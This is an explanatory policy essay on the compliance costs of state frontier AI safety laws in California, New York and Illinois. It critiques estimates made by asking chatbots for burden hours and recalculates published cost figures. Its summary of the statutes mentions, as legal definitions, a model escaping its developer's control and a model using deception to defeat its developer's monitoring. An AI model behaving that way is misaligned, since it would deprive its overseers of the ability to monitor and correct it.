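# The uncertain compliance costs of frontier AI laws, and the case for rules aimed at risk

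## What frontier AI laws require and how the dispute over their cost arose

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Three American states have enacted such laws. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. The laws address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They work mostly through disclosure. A developer must publish how it manages these dangers, follow what it has published, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong.

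The cost of these laws to developers is disputed. In June 2025, while New York's bill was still before the legislature, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of staff time that compliance would take. Their estimates were quite different. Rinehart took this as a sign that the bill's costs were unpredictable, and he called for laws aimed at reducing risk instead. To judge his argument, readers need to know what the laws require and which version of the New York bill he was describing.

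### Who the laws cover

The laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots are foundation models. In all three states, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

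These laws cover few companies. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the policy-tracking firm MultiState expected an earlier version of New York's bill, with slightly different thresholds, to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others. The National Law Review likewise expects the Illinois law to cover only a handful of developers today, though more could meet its threshold as computing gets cheaper.

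These firms have to manage "catastrophic risk", which the statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Bad medical advice to one patient is well below that threshold. The harm must also come from one of three causes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

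### What the three laws demand

Under all of these laws, the central duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer chooses most of the content, but it can be fined for breaching its own framework. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out in her *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law mandates specific tests, so they leave open how much testing is enough.

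Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Much of the report is clerical, such as the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Critical safety incidents, which trigger a report to the state, include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, injury or death resulting from loss of control or tampering with model weights, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

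The details of California's law below come from Gluck, and those of New York's come from the New York State Senate's text of the amended act. The details for Illinois come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with later dates and penalties taken from the National Law Review.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
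|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Publish, follow, review yearly | Publish, follow, review yearly | Publish, follow, review yearly, from 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | By a new model's release | By a new model's release | By a new model's release, from 2028 |
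| Summary of risk assessments on internal use (large developers) | Every three months | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, from 2028 |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours, from 2028 |
| Third-party audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
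| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (large developers) | None | Every two years | Yearly, from 2027 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois is the first state to require a third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In this audit, an independent body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. Under the engrossed text, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within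 thirty days of receiving it. The audit establishes whether the developer has complied, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe.

The cost of complying with New York's act is hard to estimate from the statute for two reasons. Large developers must pay a share of the running costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the statute does not specify the amount. The office may also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, which an estimate based on the statute alone would leave out.

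However, much of New York's law will require nothing new of a firm that already complies with California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states, and SB 53 took effect a year earlier. A compliance cost is what a firm spends or forgoes because a law requires something beyond its baseline, meaning what it would have done without the law. According to the legislative findings in the amended RAISE Act, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. For a firm that already follows SB 53, the obvious additions are the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and the share of the office's costs.

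These laws may still change. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions of the covered models and developers before 1 January 2027. A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May would add a yearly check by a third-party verifier. Congress could also override the states altogether, and the Trump administration has favoured a single federal law over a patchwork of state laws. According to the National Law Review, however, federal pre-emption was still only a proposal in late July 2026, when House members introduced a bill for a uniform national standard.

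### How the RAISE Act changed on its way to becoming law

People who disagree about the cost of the RAISE Act often have different versions of the bill in mind. Senator Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores carried it in the Assembly. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly third-party audit and protected employees who disclosed serious risks. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach 5 per cent of the developer's spending on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 per cent for later ones.

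Two amended prints followed on 3 and 9 June 2025, according to the legislative record in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The 9 June print no longer contained the audit or the whistleblower section, and it had flat caps of $10 million and $30 million in place of the percentage fines. MultiState reported that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June.

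The ban on unreasonably risky releases remained after those cuts, both in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as passed and in the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. But she signed it on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, which included removing the ban. Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless California's text replaced New York's entirely, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise adopted much of the California law while keeping some New York provisions.

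According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the earlier article with one that has no ban on release, much lower fines, and a start date of 1 January 2027. The December text was due to take effect after ninety days, a period that ended on 19 March, so on a literal reading the ban may have been law for about a week before Hochul signed the amendment.

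During negotiations over New York's bill in December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cited a source who said the redraft removed both the release ban and the duty to report security incidents. The ban was removed, but the final act kept the reporting duty, with a 72-hour deadline. A cost estimate based on the Axios report would omit one of the act's more demanding duties.

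### Rinehart's argument

Rinehart's op-ed appeared on 11 June 2025, two days after the last amended print of the bill and one day before the bill passed. But he lists third-party audits, whistleblower protection and fines of 5 to 15 per cent among its contents, and those provisions come from the March text. He does not state which print he gave the language models. If he gave them the March print, their estimates of hours include work around an audit that the bill no longer required.

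His argument comes down to three claims:

1. The models' estimates disagree. They ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 burden hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year.
2. The disagreement shows that the law's costs are unpredictable.
3. Laws should therefore prioritise effective risk mitigation.

Burden hours, the usual unit of official paperwork estimates, are the staff hours a duty takes. The first-year cost is the cost of setting up compliance, and the ongoing cost is the yearly cost of maintaining it. The spread is the difference between the lowest and highest of several estimates of the same cost.

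The models' estimates clearly varied widely, but Rinehart's argument depends on two further inferences. The first is that the spread among the estimates reflects something about the law itself. Rinehart draws this inference with some caution, writing that the models' failure to converge "suggests" how unpredictable the legislation "could prove". The second is that unpredictable costs call for a different kind of law. This inference is a reconstruction, since Rinehart simply follows the numbers with a call for "laws that prioritize effective risk mitigation over regulatory theater".

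He also has reasons for that recommendation that do not depend on the cost estimates. He thinks that the real danger lies in access to weapons materials, that the best safeguards now sit outside the model, and that several of the bill's duties duplicate one another. The recommendation could therefore be sound even if the spread in the estimates did not support it. Evidence that the bill's costs were unpredictable would also not show that a law aimed at risk would have more predictable costs.

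### Procedures, risks and guesswork

The main objection concerns that last gap. If a law requires a firm to keep risk low but doesn't name the procedures that would satisfy it, the firm has to guess what to do. This guessing may be expensive in ways that a count of paperwork hours would not capture.

The objection depends on how a rule is designed. A compliance-focused rule requires a firm to carry out named procedures, such as filing, record-keeping or publishing. New York's transparency report is a clear example, since the statute lists each item it must contain. A risk-focused rule requires a firm to keep a risk acceptably low but lets it choose how. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 included such a rule, which required developers to put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A vague rule's requirements are settled only after a firm has acted,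 when a regulator or court rules on them. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was vague in this way, because a developer could test for months, release in good faith, and then learn from a judge that the risk had been unreasonable.

The safeguards duty was also vague, which is the problem with it. Risk-focused rules can be precise, for example by setting a numerical limit on a measurable risk, but none of the three states has set such a limit. Procedural rules can also be unclear. New York's 72-hour period can begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and lawyers can disagree about when that was.

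Critics of the RAISE Act have called it both too vague and too rigid. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-policy blog, complained of a lack of clear guidance in advance, and also warned that compulsory audits would create rigid compliance costs with no demonstrable gain in safety. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* relays the charge that the act's definitions are far too vague. Each complaint may be fair, but the usual way to fix vagueness is to spell out procedures, which is what critics of rigidity object to. One common compromise is a safe harbour, a stated practice that counts as compliance if the firm follows it. All three laws contain a small one, which lets a developer meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the report inside a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

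The history of the New York text is awkward for Rinehart. The safeguards duty and the release ban came closest to regulating risk directly, but he objected to the ban, asking why a model that had passed an audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. New York has since dropped both clauses, leaving mostly requirements to publish, file and report.

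## How a compliance cost estimate is built

Duties to publish, file and report take up staff time, and governments usually estimate their cost from that time. An analyst works out what a law newly requires, estimates the hours it will take, and multiplies them by a wage and the number of firms affected. California's privacy regulator published a detailed example in August 2024, when it was drafting new rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, its economists Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of some changes to existing privacy rules and of three new sets of duties. Firms would have to audit their cybersecurity every year, assess the risks of how they use personal data, and give people rights over automated decisions about them.

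The regulator narrowed these rules before its board voted for them on 24 July 2025 (Metaverse Law, *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval*, 2025). They received final approval that September (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief*, 2025). The 2024 figures therefore show how the method works, but they do not estimate the cost of the rules now in force.

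### The formula

For a single duty, the first-year cost is:

C₁ = N × H × W

N is the number of firms the duty covers. H is the number of hours of work beyond its baseline that each firm needs in the first year. W is the cost of one hour of that work. Adding up C₁ for every duty gives the first-year cost of the law.

The cost over ten years is:

PV = C₁ + C₂/(1 + r) + C₃/(1 + r)² + … + C₁₀/(1 + r)⁹

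C₂ to C₁₀ are the costs in years 2 to 10. The discount rate, r, determines how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. The present value, PV, is the sum of all ten years' costs after discounting.

For the risk-assessment rule, the California economists put H at 120 hours and W at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. With N at 52,326 firms, the first-year cost is about $354 million. Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the estimate, so it makes sense to first check the input the analyst knew least about.

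### Listing the duties and subtracting the baseline

Behnke and colleagues went through the changes to the existing rules clause by clause and dropped any that only restated current law. One clause required mobile apps to contain a link to the firm's privacy policy. They assumed that 43 per cent of covered firms had an app, that 65 per cent of those apps lacked the link, and that adding it would take a developer half an hour. These assumptions gave a statewide cost of about $666,000. Another clause required a link in the app's settings menu, and they assigned it no cost because the same half hour of work would satisfy both clauses.

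The most important choice in listing duties is how often each one recurs. A firm may need several risk assessments, one for each way it uses personal data. The economists made no assumption about how many, and took the first assessment to account for most of the cost. Frontier AI laws raise the same problem with transparency reports, since a developer that releases six new models in a year must publish six reports.

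The baseline affects the risk-assessment figure even more. The economists say a complete assessment typically takes several employees some months. They attributed only 120 hours to the new rule because they thought existing law, especially the ban on unfair business practices, already required firms to weigh the benefits of using personal data against the harms. On that view, the rule added only the work of organising and recording the results. They also assumed that every firm fully obeyed existing law.

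This is a reasonable way to isolate what a new rule adds, but it may describe real firms badly. A company that has never weighed those benefits and harms will have to start from nothing and will probably spend far more than 120 hours. The economists would attribute the extra hours to the older law, which may suit a legislator but doesn't help a company drawing up a budget. But they also pushed their estimate up by not reducing it for firms that already do much of the same work under the European Union's data protection law or Colorado's privacy law.

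For New York's RAISE Act, subtracting the baseline could remove most of the cost, given the overlap with California's SB 53.

### Hours and wages

The 120 hours came from conversations with industry sources whom the economists did not name. The figure for automated decisions had even weaker support, because it was the economists' own judgement, informed by the hours that industry experts had suggested for the other rules. They assumed that compliance would take four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or about a quarter of a year, which gives 240 to 360 hours. Neither figure rests on records of the time firms actually spent, which makes hours the weakest input in the California estimate.

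The wages are better documented, although the mix of staff is a guess. The economists took the average hourly wages of clerical staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), and weighted them equally. The cost per firm would fall from $6,768 to about $3,100 if clerical staff did all the work, and rise to about $12,100 if lawyers did. The wages exclude benefits and overheads.

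Estimates rise further if firms hire outside help. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) reworked the California figures using $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, a rate taken from a website that collects contractors' pay. This raised the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760 a firm. If all 52,326 firms hired consultants at that rate, the first-year cost would be about $929 million instead of $354 million. For automated decisions, he replaced the official rate of $91.14 an hour for a software developer with $395 for a contract engineer.

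Rinehart is probably right that many small firms would pay for outside help, but he is wrong that every estimate in the California assessment assumes in-house work. For the cybersecurity audits, Behnke and colleagues expected firms with less than $100 million in revenue to do the work themselves, in 750 hours at $75 an hour, or $56,250. Firms with $100 million to $1 billion in revenue would hire a small outside auditor for 1,000 hours at $150 an hour, or $150,000. The largest firms would hire an established auditor for 1,250 hours at $290 an hour, or $362,500. That last figure is the assessment's closest equivalent to the cost of the yearly audit in Illinois's frontier AI law, although a cybersecurity audit checks different things.

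Multiplying the official hours by a consultant's rate may also overstate the cost. A consultant who has done the same job for twenty other clients should need less time than a firm's own staff doing it for the first time.

### Counting the firms

No database lists the firms that the CCPA covers, so the economists built their count from industry statistics. They estimated that 24,667 firms in California had more than $28 million in yearly revenue, enough to bring them under the law. They added 500 registered data brokers and 27,159 smaller firms in industries that might buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households. They acknowledged that the count of smaller firms was probably much too high. If businesses with fewer than five employees never handle that much data, that count drops to 5,541 and the total to about 31,000. But the economists also left out every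 firm without a physical presence in California, because the assessment was meant to cover only Californian businesses.

They were also unsure how many of the 52,326 firms would have to carry out a risk assessment, so they ran three scenarios. If 25 per cent of firms were covered, the first-year cost would be $89 million. At 50 per cent it would be $177 million, and at 100 per cent $354 million. They used the average, $207 million, as their main estimate.

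Averaging here amounts to assuming that 58 per cent of firms are covered, and the economists offer no evidence for that share. They write elsewhere that nearly all firms under the CCPA would meet at least one of the criteria for a risk assessment. Rinehart objects to the averaging, and he is right about risk assessments, because $354 million fits the economists' own reasoning better. His objection is weaker for the rule on automated decisions, because the economists had no data on how many firms used automated systems in the ways it covered.

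### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

With frontier AI laws, the number of firms is small and fairly well known, so most of the uncertainty is about how many hours each firm will spend on compliance. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced this situation when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have covered anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws also use, or acquiring a very large computing cluster. These companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter what they planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days about their training runs, model weight security and safety test results.

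BIS estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company, the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The proposal does not break the 5,000 hours down by task, put a wage on them or separate the first year from later ones, so critics can't say which part of the total is wrong. According to Rinehart, the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that the figure was far too low. He also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments firm Pundi X. Even the lower amount would be more than $1,700 an hour if spread over 333 hours, so Wan must have assumed many more hours or included costs other than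 staff time.

The rule was meant to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". There is no sign that the Commerce Department made the rule final or formally withdrew it. If it never took effect, there are no quarterly filings to check the 5,000-hour estimate against. The nearest evidence would be the time companies spent on a compulsory survey BIS sent them in January 2024, but the proposal gives no figure for it.

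### Later years and discounting

Compliance usually costs less once a firm has set up its procedures. Behnke and colleagues estimate that each later year costs 15 to 30 per cent as much as the first, starting near the top of that range and gradually falling. For risk assessments, this gives $31 million to $62 million a year, or 18 to 36 hours a firm. They based the percentages for cybersecurity audits on other security standards, under which renewing a certificate costs less than getting the first one. They used the same percentages for risk assessments and automated decisions, where the comparison with renewing a certificate is less obvious.

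With a discount rate of 2 per cent, nine yearly payments of $1, starting a year from now, are worth $8.16 today. The ten-year cost of the risk-assessment rule therefore lies between these two totals:

- $207 million + ($31 million × 8.16) = $460 million
- $207 million + ($62 million × 8.16) = $713 million

Some analysts discount the first year as well, which lowers the totals to about $451 million and $699 million.

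The percentage chosen for later years has a large effect because those years make up 55 per cent of the lower total and 71 per cent of the higher one. The discount rate has less effect, since raising it from 2 to 7 per cent would only reduce the higher total to about $611 million. Frontier AI laws require quarterly summaries, yearly reviews and a report for each new model, so their later years may cost a larger share of the first year's amount than California's economists assumed.

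### A discrepancy of a factor of ten

Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of the same rule at $4 billion to $7 billion, about ten times the totals above, though he says he used the official numbers and a 2 per cent discount rate. His other ten-year figures are too high by about the same factor. The table compares his published totals with a recalculation that uses the official hours and firm counts, his wage rates, and later-year costs at 15 to 30 per cent of the first year's.

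| Rule and assumptions | First year | Each later year | Ten years, recalculated | Ten years, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, average of three scenarios | $207 million | $31–62 million | $0.46–0.71 billion | $4–7 billion |
| Risk assessment, all firms | $354 million | $53–106 million | $0.79–1.22 billion | $8–12 billion |
| Risk assessment, all firms using consultants | $929 million | up to $279 million | up to $3.2 billion | $32 billion |
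| Automated decisions, average of three scenarios | $835 million | $125–250 million | $1.9–2.9 billion | $18–28 billion |
| Automated decisions, all firms | $1.43 billion | $215–429 million | $3.2–4.9 billion | $31–49 billion |
| Automated decisions, all firms using contractors | $6.2 billion | up to $1.86 billion | up to $21.4 billion | $210 billion |

The last two rows use 300 hours per firm, which is the midpoint of the official range and reproduces the official figure of $835 million.

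If no later year costs more than the first, the risk-assessment rule can cost at most $2.07 billion over ten years, which is ten times its first-year cost. That is about half of Rinehart's lower figure. A longer time horizon doesn't explain the gap. Even if firms paid $62 million a year for ever, the present value at 2 per cent would be about $3.3 billion.

Rinehart's totals also conflict with the official cost estimate for the whole package. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) gives $3.5 billion for 2027, $900 million for each of the next two years and $800 million for 2030. The economists' average over ten years was $1.0 billion a year, or roughly $10 billion in all. His figures for risk assessments and automated decisions alone total between $22 billion and $35 billion, and they leave out the cybersecurity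 audits, the most expensive part.

A misplaced decimal point may have caused this pattern, but the article has no correction or explanation of the difference, so for now the recalculated totals are the ones to use. The per-firm costs of $6,768 and $17,760 are correct. The ten-year risk-assessment totals that Rinehart derived from language models' estimates of the hours are also about ten times too high.

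### What hours leave out

For frontier developers, the costs that an hours estimate omits are probably larger than the ones it includes. The highest first-year estimate in Rinehart's op-ed on the RAISE Act was 2,810 hours, which would cost about $815,000 at $290 an hour, the highest rate in the California assessment. Any company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in more than that in an average day. So if the RAISE Act heavily burdens these companies, staff hours are unlikely to be the main reason.

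Delay could easily cost more than the staff time. If a developer holds back a finished model while its staff complete a risk assessment, it loses sales. For a product that earns $500 million a year, a one-week delay postpones about $9.6 million of revenue, nearly twelve times the cost of those 2,810 hours. The loss is smaller than that because some customers will simply buy a week later, but an estimate based only on staff hours would omit it.

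A rule can also lead a firm to abandon a product. California's draft barred firms from using personal data where the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Behnke and colleagues recognised that this could cost firms revenue, but set the loss at zero because they thought the law on unfair practices already forbade such uses. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the legislature later removed, could have been far more expensive. A developer that could not sell a model it had already trained would have lost most of what it spent on training, but an estimate based on staff hours would have included only the time spent on paperwork.

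Compliance costs also include the commercial harm from disclosing sensitive information. BIS described the information it wanted from AI companies as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, although the Federal Register notice promised to keep it confidential. The state laws go further and require developers to publish their frameworks, where competitors can read them. The size of the harm depends on how much detail a developer has to include and what it may redact.

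Regulators' fees can be another compliance cost. California's privacy regulator expected to spend $44,625 on a web portal and about $129,000 a year on staff time, which the economists counted as a cost to the state. New York will instead charge large frontier developers a share of its new office's costs. If the office cost a hypothetical $5 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million every year, which is more than the 2,810 hours would cost.

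Finally, a firm that breaks the rules may face penalties. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, failing to report could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The fine would be trivial for a company of this size, but the threat of prison might persuade its executives to pay for far more legal review than the filing needed. New York's fines can reach millions of dollars. An analyst would price this risk by multiplying each penalty by the chance of incurring it and adding the cost of a legal defence. The chance of a penalty is hardest to estimate when a firm can't tell in advance what counts as a violation.

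## Using language models to estimate the hours

Hours were the weakest input in California's cost estimate, so a better way to estimate them would be valuable. In 2025 Rinehart tried asking chatbots for estimates, in March for three proposed rules, in June for New York's RAISE Act, and in September for a California bill on automated decisions.

The analyst gives a chatbot the text of a law and tells it to act as a compliance officer at a company the law covers. The analyst then asks how many hours the company would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. The chatbot usually replies with a list of tasks and a range of hours for each. The sum of these ranges is H in the cost formula.

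A chatbot's estimate of compliance hours is an educated guess based on patterns in its training text, because it has no timesheets to consult. That text may well include official burden estimates and the complaints of trade groups. If the chatbot has learned from official estimates, its agreement with them is weak evidence that its estimate is right.

Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people, used language models to simulate each of them, and measured how well the simulations reproduced the real people's attitudes and behaviour. He suggests simulating compliance staff from different industries and with different levels of experience in the same way. His own tests did not use interviews or compare the models' answers with those of real compliance officers.

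### The March 2025 test

Rinehart tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok on California's draft rules for risk assessments and automated decisions, and on the Commerce Department's reporting rule for AI developers. The table gives the hours per company. For risk assessments, he reports Claude's and Grok's answers as one range.

| Rule and period | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
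|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | within 400–580 | within 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | within 150–240 | within 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Automated decisions, each later year | 36–108 | 40–150 | above official | above official |
| Commerce Department reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

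The first-year figures don't support Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". Only five of the nine are clearly above the official ones, and four of those five concern the California rules. ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce Department's rule was below the official figure, its range for automated decisions was lower at both ends, and its range for risk assessments started below 120 hours.

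Rinehart later described the result more cautiously, writing in his June op-ed on the RAISE Act that the models often came close to the official figures but projected higher ongoing costs. That description is more accurate, but it understates the first-year gap for risk assessments, where Claude's and Grok's estimates were 3.3 to 4.8 times the official hours.

His case is stronger for later years. Over ten years, the official estimate for risk assessments totals 282 to 444 hours per company. ChatGPT's answers give 450 to 1,600 hours, and Claude's and Grok's give 1,750 to 2,740, all above the official range. Claude's and Grok's totals exceed it mainly because those models put each later year at about 40 per cent of the first year's hours, compared with the official 15 to 30 per cent. The models could be right, but their percentages aren't based on data.

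ChatGPT gave the same range for later years, 40 to 150 hours, for both California rules, even though one requires a written assessment and the other requires changes to software. The match may be a coincidence, or ChatGPT may have given a generic figure for privacy compliance.

The Commerce Department comparison is the least informative, because the official average of 333 hours is based on the assumption that 15 companies would have to report. Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours is more than three times that average, but if only four companies had to report, the official average would be 1,250 hours, which is higher than Claude's estimate.

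Rinehart also used Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours to put the ten-year cost of risk assessments at $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion, which he described as ten times the official cost. Both figures in that comparison are inflated tenfold by the same error as his other ten-year totals. With the official wage and all 52,326 firms, Claude's and Grok's hours give a cost of about $4.8 billion to $7.5 billion. The official hours give $0.79 billion to $1.22 billion for the same firms, so the cost based on the models' hours is about six times the official one.

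### The RAISE Act and a much broader bill

For the RAISE Act, the models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year estimates equal roughly half to one and a third full-time jobs.

The chatbots' estimates varied more for later years, where the highest was 5.7 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times for the first year. One possible reason is that the ongoing work the bill requires depends on how many models a developer releases and how many safety incidents it has. The bill doesn't specify either number, so each estimate had to rely on assumptions about both.

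In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) then applied the method to Assembly Bill 1018 (AB 1018), adding Google's Gemini as a fourth model. The bill would cover far more firms than a frontier AI law because it concerns automated systems that influence decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. The ten-year estimates ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm, a 13.4-fold difference.

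Part of that difference comes from comparing different kinds of companies. The lowest figure is Gemini's for a company that uses such a system, and the highest is Claude's for a company that builds one. The bill gives the two different duties. The $8.3 million figure also looks too high. In Claude's answers, a developer's first-year cost is at most $132,000, and ten years at double that amount would total about $2.6 million.

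Several other differences came from assumptions the prompt left open. Grok's figures were initially based on two automated systems per company, so Rinehart adjusted them to one. Gemini's response gave no figure for the audits due to start in 2030, describing the time needed as "highly variable". Rinehart also left the wage rates to the models, and Gemini's estimate used $150 to $250 an hour while Claude's used about $85 to $110. Fixing all of these inputs in advance would probably have brought the estimates closer together.

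Rinehart also multiplied the costs per firm by the number of businesses in the affected industries. He found that the cost to the economy could reach the trillions even if only 5 per cent of those businesses had to comply. He cautions that the matching of firms to industries makes these totals overstate the actual impact. The totals also depend on the same doubtful ten-year figures.

### One estimate, line by line

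A range of hours is hard to judge without knowing the tasks it covers. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an itemised document that a Claude user generated and shared publicly, estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year.

Rinehart may have used this document, but this is unconfirmed. It is labelled as a compliance officer's assessment for a frontier model company, which fits his method. Its figure of 1,600 hours also matches the top of his range for later years. However, its first-year maximum is 2,800 hours, while his is 2,810, and it lists fines of $10 million and $30 million, while his op-ed describes fines of 5 and 15 per cent of computing costs.

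The document divides the work into eight items:

| Item | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) | In the bill as passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | 200–300 | 100–150 | Yes |
| Publication and reporting to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes |
| Yearly third-party audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Safety incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes |
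| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 | 60–80 | No |
| Legal and compliance infrastructure | 400–500 | 200–250 | Mostly |
| Duties before training begins | 150–200 | 50–75 | No |
| **Sum of the eight items** | **1,900–2,600** | **800–1,115** | |
| **Total stated in the document** | **2,100–2,800** | **1,200–1,600** | |

The stated totals are higher than the sums of their items. The first-year total is 200 hours too high at both ends of the range. The total for later years is 400 hours too high at the low end and 485 at the high end, making it nearly 50% higher than the items justify. No note explains the extra hours.

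The estimate also covers the wrong version of the bill. Its section numbers and fines match the first amended print from the New York State Senate, so it includes the audit and the whistleblower protections that the legislature later dropped. Removing those two items gives:

- First year, low: 1,900 − 300 − 200 = 1,400 hours
- First year, high: 2,600 − 400 − 250 = 1,950 hours
- Each later year, low: 800 − 200 − 60 = 540 hours
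- Each later year, high: 1,115 − 280 − 80 = 755 hours

Two further deductions seem justified. The first is the time for duties before training. These applied only to companies that were not yet large developers, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) as passed no longer contained them. The second is the 150 to 200 hours the document allows for reviewing contracts, apparently because of a clause that voided certain contract terms shifting liability away from the developer. The Act as passed no longer contained that clause either. Without these items, the first year takes 1,100 to 1,550 hours.

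These corrections cut the low estimate almost in half, from 2,100 hours to 1,100, which is close to the lowest figure in Rinehart's range. They involve only the addition and the text of the bill, and leave the judgements about how long each task takes unchanged.

The remaining hours include work that developers may already have done. The largest item is the 400 to 600 hours for a safety and security protocol, which the document estimates as if the company were starting from nothing. If a company's published framework already met the bill's requirements, removing that item would leave 700 to 950 hours.

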